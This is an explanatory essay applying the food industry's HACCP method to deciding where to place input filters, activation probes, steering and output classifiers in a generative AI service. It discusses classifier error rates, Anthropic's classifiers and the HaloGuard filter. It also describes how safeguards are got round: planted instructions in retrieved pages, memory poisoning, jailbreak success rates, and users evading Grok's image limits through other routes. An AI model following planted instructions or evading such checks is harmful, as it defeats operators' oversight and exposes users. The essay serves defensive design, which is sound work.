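# Where to place control points in a generative AI pipeline

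## Background: how a model produces an answer, and how food safety uses control points

A generative AI service turns a request into text, code or images by running a trained model. The company that operates it can examine the request before the model starts, read the model's internal state, alter the process that picks each word, or examine the answer before the user sees it. Each intervention adds expense or delay, and most sometimes block harmless requests.

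Food manufacturers have a similar problem. A factory has dozens of steps, contamination can enter at many of them, and no one can watch them all equally closely. The industry decides where control is essential using a standard method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). No published standard appears to apply HACCP to language models, so applying it to them is an analogy that holds better in some places than in others.

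### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant with coding tools to check whether a company's login server has a known weakness and to write a script that tests for it. The user could be a network administrator doing routine work or someone planning a break-in. The hazard is that the assistant gives substantial help with a cyberattack.

The service first assembles the model's input. It puts the operator's standing instructions and the earlier conversation before the user's new message. Often it also adds retrieved text, meaning web pages, documents or source files that a search step selected as relevant. The model receives all of this as one long sequence, with little more than formatting markers to show which part came from whom.

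A program called a tokeniser cuts the sequence into tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions in the sequence to each vector, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. The vectors that pass between layers are the model's activations. They encode what the model has computed about the text so far, which can include information that isn't explicit in the text.

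After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the score of entry $i$, the probability that this entry comes next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. With three candidate tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature sharpens them to about 87%, 12% and 2%. The service draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 such rounds, so a check that runs on every token has to be cheap.

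Some of the model's output consists of tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a command, open a file or search the web. The surrounding software carries out each call and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. Because of this loop, new text can enter long after a check on the original prompt has finished, and a command can take effect on a real server before anyone has read the answer. Most services also stream, sending tokens to the user's screen as the model produces them. Unless the service holds the text back, the user will have seen much of the answer before a check on the finished version can run.

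The four controls sit at successive points along this path:

- An input filter is a classifier that judges the prompt before the model answers.
- An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the activations while the model processes the prompt or writes the answer.
- Sampling-time steering changes the activations, or the next-token probabilities that follow from them, while the model generates.
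- An output classifier judges the generated text or tool call, either piece by piece as it appears or once it is complete.

### Scores, false alarms and misses

Input filters, probes and output classifiers all give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises the more the item resembles the harmful examples in the training data. The operator sets a decision threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. The scores rank items, but a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of harm only if someone has calibrated the scores.

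Two rates describe how well the flagging works. The example below uses invented counts for a day with 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate.

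The two rates have different denominators, so when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that nearly all flagged requests are harmless. In the table, roughly half of the 189 flagged requests are harmful. If both rates stayed the same but the 100 harmful requests arrived among a million, the classifier would still catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 harmless requests, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

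### From space food to a food code

HACCP came out of the American space programme. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) dates it to 1959, when the food company Pillsbury became a contractor for space food, while NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* puts the partnership in the early 1960s. Howard Bauman, a microbiologist, led the work at Pillsbury. Paul Lachance, at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, set strict limits on microbes in anything the astronauts would eat. Scientists at the US Army laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, were the third partner.

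They started with the usual method of testing the finished food. Lachance later recalled that in the early days of the Gemini missions, his team destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. According to Stier and Sperber, manufacturers had to test so much product that little remained to eat. If one package in a thousand is contaminated, an inspector has to open about 3,000 packages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is contaminated, and opened packages can't be used on a flight.

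The alternative came from engineering. Beginning in 1963, the Apollo programme gave its contractors reliability guidelines that drew on failure mode and effects analysis, a military technique for listing the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. Stier and Sperber write that the critical control point apparently came from munitions makers who wanted reliable shells. So the method had already moved from one industry to another before it reached food, and nothing in its origin ties it to bacteria. Unlike AI services, though, shells and food do not adapt to get past an inspection.

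Lachance and Bauman settled on three principles: analyse the hazards, find the points where someone can control them, and monitor those points. Pillsbury presented the system at a national conference on food protection in 1971, but it drew little enthusiasm. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' association petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations. The agency had Pillsbury train its inspectors in September 1972, with 11 days of classes and 10 days of evaluating canneries, and it published rules for canned food the next year. Pillsbury soon added critical limits and corrective actions to the three principles. In the 1990s two expert committees, one American and one international, added verification and documentation, which brought the number to seven.

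HACCP's effect on food safety is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. An FDA adviser told NASA that the results are hard to measure because public health agencies got better at detecting outbreaks while companies got better at preventing them. Between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known American *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose, while the number of confirmed cases they caused fell. This is consistent with HACCP working, but much else changed in those years.

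### The seven principles in a milk plant

The current international text is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (CXC 1-1969, 2022). It is part of the Codex Alimentarius, a food code that two United Nations agencies maintain through a joint commission. The 2020 revision moved HACCP from an annex into the main text and added validation to the principles (Surak, 2021, *Codex Principles of Food Hygiene 3.0*). The 2022 edition added tools for identifying critical control points, including a decision tree.

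Before applying the first principle, a company assembles a team, describes the product and its users, draws a flow diagram, and checks the diagram by walking the factory floor. In a worked example from Dairy Food Safety Victoria, an Australian regulator, a fictional dairy receives raw milk below 5 °C. The milk goes through a pasteuriser into a holding tank, then to filling, packing, cold storage and dispatch. Once the diagram is ready, a company applies the seven principles as follows.

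1. Conduct a hazard analysis and identify control measures. Codex wants each hazard specific and its source stated. For raw milk, one is the bacterium *Coxiella burnetii*, which can come from infected animals. The control measure is heat. A 2004 draft of the Codex milk code, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, FAO, takes this organism as its benchmark because it is the most heat-resistant pathogen likely to be in milk, leaving aside those that form spores.

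2. Determine the critical control points (CCPs). A CCP is a step where control of a significant hazard is essential and where losing control could release unsafe food. Pasteurisation is the obvious one in a dairy, since chilling slows bacteria without reliably killing them. In the United States, FDA requires milk plants that join the voluntary HACCP programme to manage pasteurisation as a CCP.

3. Establish validated critical limits. A critical limit is a measurable value that shows whether the CCP is under control. The milk code starts from a target, at least a 100,000-fold reduction in *Coxiella*, and arrives at 72 °C for 15 seconds in continuous flow, or 63 °C for 30 minutes in a vat. Cream needs at least 75 °C for 15 seconds, because of its fat. FAO also warns against extrapolating: at 80 °C the calculated time would be about 0.22 seconds, too short for anyone to confirm by experiment.

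4. Monitor the CCPs. In an American model plan for dairies, *Modified Decision Tree for HACCP*, the milk must reach at least 161 °F (just under 72 °C) where it leaves the holding tube. The operator checks and signs the temperature chart every two hours and after each production run.

5. Establish corrective actions for a deviation, which is a failure to stay within a critical limit. The same plan tells the operator to divert the flow, isolate the affected milk, have quality assurance evaluate it, decide what becomes of it, and write everything down. On continuous-flow equipment the first step is automatic: a valve sends under-heated milk back to the tank it came from. FDA also requires the computer that controls such a valve to fail safe when it loses power, and forbids any other computer to override it.

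6. Validate the plan, then verify that it is working. Validation happens before use and verification during it. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, whose level falls sharply under pasteurisation, so a negative test straight after heating confirms that the heat did its work. Thermometers need checking too, at least every three months under the American rules.

7. Keep documentation and records. For a dairy these include the temperature charts, the calibration results, the account of every deviation, and the scientific support for the limits. Before HACCP, inspectors saw only what was happening on the day of their visit.

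The third principle makes the system practical because it lets the operator monitor temperature and time instead of counting bacteria during production. Earlier experiments have linked a given temperature and time to a known reduction in the hazard. Codex Alimentarius prefers physical and chemical measurements because they are quick enough to act on before the product leaves. A step in an AI pipeline needs an equivalent measurement to be called a CCP, one that is quick to take and tied to a known reduction in the hazard. A classifier's score for a single prompt is a poor candidate because it describes the prompt and doesn't show whether the classifier itself is working.

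### What has to be in place first

A dairy with a perfect pasteuriser would still make people ill if its building were filthy. Codex Alimentarius therefore requires a company to have general safeguards, called prerequisite programmes, running before it begins the hazard analysis. They cover cleaning, pest control, staff hygiene and training, maintenance, checks on incoming goods, and the ability to trace and recall a product. According to the text, "HACCP application will not be effective without prior implementation of prerequisite programmes".

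One reason is that heat kills a proportion of the organisms present, so the number that survive depends on how many went in. A 100,000-fold reduction turns 1,000 organisms per litre into one per hundred litres, but it turns 10 million per litre into 100 per litre. The temperature chart looks identical in both cases. Milk can also be contaminated again after heating if it passes through a dirty filling machine.

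CCPs also require much more attention than hygiene measures. Hygiene measures mostly work against hazards in general, and when one lapses, the company usually corrects the procedure and leaves the product alone. A CCP needs a validated limit, scheduled or continuous monitoring, and action on the affected product every time the limit is not met. A factory can sustain that at a handful of steps, but only if ordinary hygiene keeps the other hazards small. Stier and Sperber attribute most food safety failures in companies that use HACCP to lapses in hygiene, and fewer to defects in the HACCP system itself. They give no counts, and both have spent their careers promoting HACCP, but their claim fits the fact that hygiene has to control the hazards at every step without a CCP.

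A model provider has rough equivalents. It can filter material on dangerous subjects out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. It can give the model refusal training, which rewards it for declining harmful requests. It can also use account controls, which check who customers are, limit how much they can send, and close accounts that break the rules. All of these are in place before the administrator's question about the login server arrives. Refusal training fits the category least well, since developers often aim it at particular harms. But Codex does allow for hygiene measures that target one hazard and need closer attention than the rest, such as disinfecting surfaces against *Listeria*.

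The argument about initial load also applies to models, up to a point. If a model produces 1,000 harmful answers a day and an output classifier misses 10% of them, 100 reach users. If better refusal training cuts the 1,000 to 10, about one reaches users. This assumes that the miss rate stays at 10%, which is a less safe assumption for models than for milk. The few harmful answers that remain after refusal training may come disproportionately from skilled attackers, who are also the most likely to disguise the output.

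### Cooking and metal detection

Control measures in a food factory either change the product or only inspect it. Pasteurisation heats all the milk equally, so no one needs to know which litres contain bacteria. A metal detector inspects each package and triggers the rejection of those that seem to contain metal, so it can reject good packages and miss contaminated ones.

In American practice, an inspection step can be a CCP, even though HACCP's founders distrusted end-product testing. *Metal Inclusion*, a chapter of FDA's guidance for processors, gives the example of a company that makes breaded fish with saws, batter machines and wire conveyor belts, all of which can shed metal. If the product passes through a metal detector at or after the last step where metal is a significant hazard, the company should make that final detection the CCP, and the earlier steps then need no controls of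 their own for metal fragments. A metal detector can check every package and leave it fit to eat, whereas the laboratory tests that used up the astronauts' food destroyed samples and gave only indirect evidence about the rest.

The critical limit for such a step concerns the machine. *Presence of Foreign Material in Meat or Poultry Products*, a directive from the US meat inspection service (FSIS), gives the example of a working detector calibrated to a specific standard. Staff can monitor this limit by running a seeded sample, which contains metal of a known size, through the detector to see whether the alarm goes off.

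Input filters, probes and output classifiers are all inspecting controls. They give a verdict without changing the answer, and the service must then act on it, for example by refusing or stopping the stream. Everything in the table of counts applies to them, and anything they miss passes through unchanged. Sampling-time steering is more like cooking, because it changes what the model writes. A service that steers every answer doesn't need to identify dangerous requests first, but it also changes the reply to the administrator who only wanted to test her own server. Steering is also less well measured than pasteurisation, for which experiments have shown how much of the hazard 15 seconds at 72 °C removes.

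## What counts as a hazard, and where it can enter

A HACCP team starts by listing hazards, and any hazard it leaves out gets no critical control point. Codex Alimentarius gives metal fragments from blades broken during chopping as an example of a specific hazard. Assuming the hazard's control is absent, the team estimates how likely each hazard is to occur at an unacceptable level and how badly it would hurt people. Otherwise, an existing control would hide the hazard. A dairy that examined only its pasteurised milk would find no *Coxiella* and could conclude that it needed no pasteuriser.

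The team also has to consider how people actually use the product. Codex mentions a soup mix that the maker expects customers to boil, but many are known to stir it uncooked into a dip, so the maker has to plan for that use too.

### From "harmful content" to a hazard

AI companies often describe what they want to prevent as "harmful content". As an entry in a hazard analysis this is too vague, because it names no cause and so gives no hint of where a control should go. Three entries for the assistant with coding tools could read:

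1. The assistant gives a user substantial help with a cyberattack, because the user hides the purpose of the request and the model has the skill to fulfil it.
2. The assistant sends a company's private files to an outsider, because a web page that it retrieved contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the model follows them.
3. The assistant deletes live customer data during honest maintenance work, because it mistakes the production server for a test copy.

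An input filter that reads the user's prompt might catch the disguised request, but it can't catch the planted instructions or the mistaken deletion, because in both cases the user asked for something innocent. The deletion would also get past most output classifiers, because the command is short and ordinary and contains no harmful content. Codex similarly warns against grouping all harmful microbes together, because bacteria that form spores can need different controls from those that don't.

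Likelihood is harder to estimate for generative AI than for food, where companies can draw on surveys, recalls and outbreak records. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise probabilities. A coarse band is often enough for a decision. Suppose a service handles ten million coding requests a day, and its team can estimate only that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 would give an attacker real help if nothing stopped them. That makes 100 to 1,000 cases a day, and the hazard is significant at either end of the band.

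### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic published something close to a hazard analysis for cybersecurity when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 after a suspension. It listed the activities that the model's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development, theft of data | Block all |
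| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

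Anthropic puts these activities in the prohibited category because they help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders do use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection, which they need when they rehearse an attack. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Codex tells food companies to weigh the same two factors, severity and likelihood, though Anthropic gives no figures for either.

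The list sorts requests by activity rather than cause, so data theft is prohibited whether the request came from a criminal or a retrieved page. That works for deciding what a classifier should flag, but it doesn't show which text the classifier needs to read. The list excludes cheating in games, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful. A HACCP team also has to state its scope, and then someone has to check that each excluded hazard that matters is assigned to someone.

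The network administrator's request from the previous section shows how fine the distinctions are. She wants to know whether her login server has a known weakness, and she wants a script that tests for it. Looking for a flaw that any scanner can find is low-risk dual use. If the script proves the flaw by breaking in, it is an exploit, which makes the request high-risk dual use. In the same sentence, she could also ask for help installing the patch, which is benign.

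### Who is asking, and what other tools already do

Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate from harmful cases of high-risk dual use: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" An administrator and an intruder could send identical prompts and receive identical scripts, but only the administrator would have permission to run them.

Food has a mild version of this problem. Peanuts are dangerous to some customers and harmless to the rest, and a label lets each customer decide. But customers with an allergy have good reason to be honest about it, while an attacker benefits from claiming to be an administrator and can do so just by typing it. No classifier, however accurate, can tell an attacker from an administrator by the prompt alone, so the evidence has to come from outside the text, such as an identity check on the account or proof that the customer controls the server.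 This is why Anthropic expects to block the whole category until it has better access controls, even though that also blocks professionals who do this work every day.

Whether a model's output is a hazard also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with a severe flaw in widely used logging software, known as Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, Anthropic's draft scale for rating such bypasses would treat the case as serious. If a model found the same flaw today, the rating would be zero, because every scanner detects it.

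A hazard analysis that compares an AI service with other tools goes out of date as those tools change, even if the service never does. This differs from milk, where *Coxiella* in one dairy's product is no less dangerous because a competitor's contains it too. If every developer uses the comparison to permit whatever its rivals' models can already do, each release lowers the measured hazard of the next, and the total help available to attackers can grow without any single step looking significant. Anthropic would reply that defenders gain as well. It cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm.

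### Drawing the flow diagram

After naming the hazards, the team has to find where they can enter. A Codex flow diagram covers every step and input, including water and air where they matter. It also shows outsourced processes, the points where products leave, and rework, which is material the factory feeds back into an earlier step. For an AI service, the path from prompt to answer described in the previous section is only the middle of such a diagram. Users reach the model by three routes, and three more sources add text along the way.

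- **Consumer app.** The provider writes the standing instructions, manages the accounts and controls what appears on the screen, so it can apply every check it has.
- **Developer interface.** Another company's software sends the prompts and supplies its own standing instructions. The provider receives the text but may know nothing about the person who typed it.
- **Third-party clouds.** A cloud company offers the model to its own customers. This corresponds to an outsourced process, and the diagram should show which company runs each check and which one keeps the logs.
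- **Retrieval.** Much of the retrieved text comes from strangers, including people who expect an assistant to read it.
- **Memory.** Notes saved from one conversation enter later ones. Wisakanto and colleagues mention memory poisoning among the new ways in which AI agents can fail. A harmful note saved on Monday can influence an answer on Friday, long after Monday's checks have finished.
- **Tools.** The results of commands come back in, much like rework, and each command is also an exit.

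Some small inputs can affect many people. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), a rule on deliberate contamination, gives the example of a ten-gallon tank of vitamin mixture that a cereal factory sprays over 100,000 servings. The factory has to count all 100,000 servings as at risk. Similarly, a paragraph in a popular code library's documentation can reach every user whose assistant looks the library up.

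The team then checks the diagram against the real operation. Under Codex, this check should cover all stages and hours of work. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why. In early January 2026, people caused an outcry by using Grok to produce undressed images of women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January Grok was telling users on the social network X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone Grok app still let people generate images without one.

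Even on X, the restriction had gaps. TechSpot reported that it stopped free users only when they addressed Grok in a public reply, so they could still edit images on the desktop site, or in the app by pressing and holding a picture. X then announced broader limits, but Matthews (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website. A researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics told *Wired* that he could still generate nudity there in ways that Grok on X no longer allowed.

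So the company had put its control on one of at least four routes to the same capability. It is unclear from these reports whether the company overlooked the others or left them open on purpose. Sending the same test request through every route would have revealed the gap in an afternoon.

### Hazards that adapt

The Grok users who moved from public replies to another menu point to the main objection to borrowing HACCP. It can be set out as an argument:

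1. HACCP relies on hazards that behave tomorrow as they did in the experiments behind the critical limits.
2. People who misuse AI change their methods when a safeguard blocks them.
3. A limit that worked against last month's methods may therefore fail against next month's.
4. So HACCP does not transfer to AI services.

The claim about stable hazards is close to the truth for food. *Guide to protecting and defending food and drink from deliberate attack* (2017), from BSI, the British standards body, credits HACCP with success against accidental contamination but says that companies have not routinely used it against deliberate attacks. The guide uses "hazard" for what arises from accident, nature or incompetence, and "threat" for what arises from ill intent. The claim that attackers adapt is also true, and it applies beyond AI. FDA observes in its rule that terrorist groups respond to stronger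 protection by turning to less protected targets.

A limit can therefore go out of date, but validated limits are only one part of the method. A company can still map its process, examine each step, monitor its safeguards and correct lapses, even when the danger is a person. Some AI hazards also involve no opponent, such as when an assistant deletes the wrong database by mistake.

FDA heard nearly the same objection when it proposed its rule. Some commenters argued that food safety deals with known risks, while defence against attackers deals with unknown and ever-changing ones, so the two need different approaches. FDA agreed that the details had to differ but kept the HACCP framework of analysing the dangers, putting measures in place, and managing them so that they keep working. Most of the changes are in the analysis. For every step, a factory must now consider how many people a contaminant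 added there could harm, how easily someone could reach the product, and whether an attacker could succeed. It must also allow for an attacker on its own staff. *Food Defense Measures*, the current text of the rule in the eCFR, also requires the factory to explain in writing why each step did or didn't need protection.

Looking for places where an attacker could act can pick out different steps from an ordinary hazard analysis. FDA's example is a tank that holds syrup. A team concerned about bacteria would check the ingredients and the heating and probably pass over the tank, while a team concerned about poisoning would notice a large volume of food under a lid that someone could open. In an AI service, memory and retrieval are like that tank. They only hold or fetch text, so a team studying accidental model failures could easily skip them.

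FDA also tells factories to assess a mixing tank as if it had no locks. If the tank would be vulnerable without them, it goes on the list, and the locks become a measure that someone has to monitor. A tank inside a fully closed system is different, because the protection is part of the equipment. Codex, by contrast, lets a team assume that ordinary hygiene is in place when it estimates how likely a hazard is. In an AI service, refusal training could be counted as hygiene or as a lock. For deliberate misuse, it is safer to treat it as a lock and estimate the hazard without it, because users have repeatedly found prompts that get around it, even though it is built into the model like the protection in a closed tank. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to the closed tank, provided that the model can't infer the material or find it with a search tool.

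Britain's counterpart is called threat assessment critical control points, or TACCP. Before drawing a flow chart, a team identifies who might want to attack the company and considers their motivation, capability and opportunity, and what might deter them. For the coding assistant, this would distinguish a bored teenager, who may give up after two refusals, from a criminal group that can keep trying for weeks from dozens of accounts. A safeguard that is adequate against the teenager can be useless against the group, and an average miss rate would not show the difference.

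TACCP offers weaker assurance than HACCP. BSI's *Food defence* (2026), the page for the latest edition of the guide, acknowledges that identifying every potential attack isn't practical, and it assumes that a company already has a system such as HACCP for accidents. Leathers and Harris, who helped steer the revision, report in *Food crime, food defence and food fraud* (2026) that it replaced "critical controls" with "proportionate controls". They describe the change as a matter of consistent terminology, but the new term suits measures that nobody has shown to reduce the danger by a known amount.

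FDA made a similar concession. It left validation and product testing out of the rule because it considers most protections against attackers unsuited to scientific validation. It also doesn't require a factory to evaluate all the affected food after a lapse, since an unlocked lid seldom means that anyone has poisoned the tank. This leniency is harder to justify for AI providers. FDA accepts that an attack on the food supply is unlikely, but a popular AI service should expect attempts every day, and some will probably succeed during an hour without a working classifier. Providers can also pay people to attack their safeguards as often as they like without hurting anyone, whereas a syrup factory can't safely test its protections with poison.

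The food industry's answer to the objection is good evidence that a HACCP-type system can be adapted to deal with attackers, but weak evidence that it stops them. FDA did not quantify the benefits of its food defence rule. It calculated that the rule would justify its cost if it prevented one catastrophic terrorist attack, with thousands of deaths, every 270 to 460 years. No one can check from experience whether the rule prevents attacks at that rate.

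The adapted method also needs more frequent reviews. American factories must redo the analysis at least every three years, and sooner if they learn of a new vulnerability or find that a protection isn't working. Three years before Fable 5, no model could do most of the activities in Anthropic's high-risk category, so for an AI service those two reasons for an early review matter much more than the three-year deadline.

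### Hazards that no single step produces

HACCP and its offshoots go through a process step by step. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts from the interactions between parts. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

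Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, one of them an image generator with an input filter and an output filter. A step-by-step analysis would check whether each filter works. Theirs also covered developers who choose a bad threshold, receive incomplete safety requirements, or run out of time before a launch. They noted that retraining or an update can give a model new abilities that its safeguards were never designed for, a cause of hazards that older engineering seldom had to consider. The paper shows that STPA can be used on AI systems, but it does not compare the results with another method's, so it is unknown how many hazards HACCP would have missed.

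STPA handles hazards like the mistaken deletion well. The input filter correctly passes an honest request, the model issues a valid command, and the tool carries it out exactly, so no component fails. The deletion happens because the model misidentifies the server it is connected to and nothing in the loop corrects the error. In STPA this is a familiar pattern, a controller whose model of the process is wrong, and the remedy is better feedback, such as a tool that reports the server's name and waits for confirmation before it deletes anything.

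STPA ends with a list of safety requirements, but a team still has to decide where to take a measurement and what value should stop the process. The team can use STPA to add hazards to its list, then return to the flow diagram to place the controls. For the deletion, the obvious place is the tool call, the last point at which the data still exists.

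## Input filters, output classifiers and classifiers that read the whole exchange

A check on a prompt, an answer or a tool call has to tell harmful text from harmless text. A list of forbidden words can't do this, because words like "exploit", "password" and "payload" appear in requests from both network administrators and intruders, and in lectures on computer security. A common solution is to use a second language model trained as a classifier, whose accuracy depends largely on the examples it learns from.

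### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the constitution lists buying restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production as harmful, and common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry as harmless.

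1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The developers add large pools of ordinary requests and answers, collected from contractors rather than customers, to keep false positives down.
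4. They fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples, which means that they continue the training of an existing model until it produces the right labels.
5. They set the decision threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to this work, chose thresholds that led to refusals in 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Developers call this step calibration, though it fixes only the cut-off and doesn't turn scores into probabilities.

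The constitution lists the hazards that the classifier is meant to catch. When a new hazard appears, the developers can add a category and generate examples without waiting for real attacks. But the classifier gets no examples of a hazard that isn't listed, and will catch it only if it resembles one that is.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first version of the classifiers. Those classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

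### HaloGuard and the harmless side of the boundary

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes a similarly built input filter that anyone can download. The filter comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its constitution has 46 files, of which 29 cover harmful areas such as offensive hacking and 17 cover ordinary ones such as programming and education. These divide into 2,940 subcategories.

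Most of the design effort went into harmless examples. Ordinary text in the training data helps prevent false positives on everyday requests. To prevent them on legitimate requests that sound harmful, HaloGuard's developers paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless one that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a different purpose. For the coding assistant, a pair might be a request to break into a company's login server and a request to explain how investigators recognise such a break-in, and a model that reacts only to the word "break-in" would misclassify one of them.

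The developers also add disguises such as role play and odd formatting to both harmful and harmless examples, so that the disguise alone doesn't reveal the label. Of the 1.26 million examples in the finished set, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary. The developers keep both halves of a pair together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model might score well on the test only because its training data covered the same topic.

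HaloGuard's constitution classes authorised security testing as harmless, while Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block penetration testing for now. So the administrator's script could pass one filter and fail the other, with both working as intended. Comparing the error rates of two classifiers makes sense only if errors are defined the same way for both.

### How well HaloGuard does

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its average F1, which falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones, was 90.9 out of 100. The best of the other open models compared, which is almost nine times as large, scored 87.0.

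The 4.3% false positive rate comes from benchmarks that contain many borderline prompts. Most real requests aren't borderline, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. A rate of 4.3% there would be far too high, since ten million harmless requests would produce 430,000 refusals. The difference in prompts also means that the 4.3% can't be compared with the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed on WildChat.

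*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% for the larger model in one place, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The extra size mainly helps catch more harmful prompts if the first figures are right, but only reduces false alarms if the second are. An operator deciding whether to pay for the larger model would have to rerun the tests.

The developers also argue that the benchmarks make HaloGuard look worse than it is. They reviewed 1,420 cases in which the model and a benchmark disagreed, and judged the benchmark wrong in just over half of them and in 77% of the apparent misses. One benchmark, for instance, labels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. With their corrections, the smaller model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%.

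Some of these corrections are clearly right, but the method favours the model. The reviewers applied HaloGuard's own constitution, and they looked only at disagreements, so they never saw harmful prompts that both the model and the benchmark had labelled harmless. The true miss rate on these benchmarks is probably between the two figures.

The results by language are more worrying. The table shows the smaller model's error rates for each language group and the share of harmful examples in that group's training data.

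| Language group | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |

At this threshold, HaloGuard would refuse about two thirds of the harmless prompts in Indic languages, the group that includes Hindi. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in the two worst groups, which it says have the smallest shares of such examples. But in its own data, the European and East Asian groups have even smaller shares and far lower false positive rates, so something else must explain most of the gap.

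Even the English figure is five times the 4.3% from the benchmarks. A classifier's false positive rate can vary widely with the text, so an operator needs to measure the rate on its own traffic, in each language its customers use.

### Before the answer and after it

An input filter runs before the model writes anything, so a blocked request leaks nothing and uses no compute to generate a response. But the filter has to allow or block a request based on the prompt alone, and the same prompt can lead to very different responses. If a user asks how someone might break into a login server, the model could produce a working attack, a general account of common weaknesses, or a refusal. A strict filter blocks many requests that would have led to acceptable answers, and a lenient one relies on the model to respond safely.

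*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that an input filter also can't check text that arrives after the prompt. An operator could run the filter again on each new piece of text, but HaloGuard was trained to recognise harmful requests from users, and a retrieved page with planted instructions may not look like one.

Long inputs also cause problems. HaloGuard's training examples had at most 1,200 tokens, and a single source file can be longer than that. The developers suggest cutting long inputs into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens each. If each window had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 16% of harmless inputs of that length. It would still miss a harmful request if every window looked harmless on its own. The developers recommend this method mainly for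 monitoring after the fact because it is slow. By the time it flags a long prompt, the user may already have the answer.

An output classifier reads the model's answer instead of guessing from the prompt, so it can flag a recognisable attack script however cleverly the user phrased the request. But a classifier that reads only the answer lacks context. "Yes, the second option, but change the port first" could be harmless or harmful depending on what came before it.

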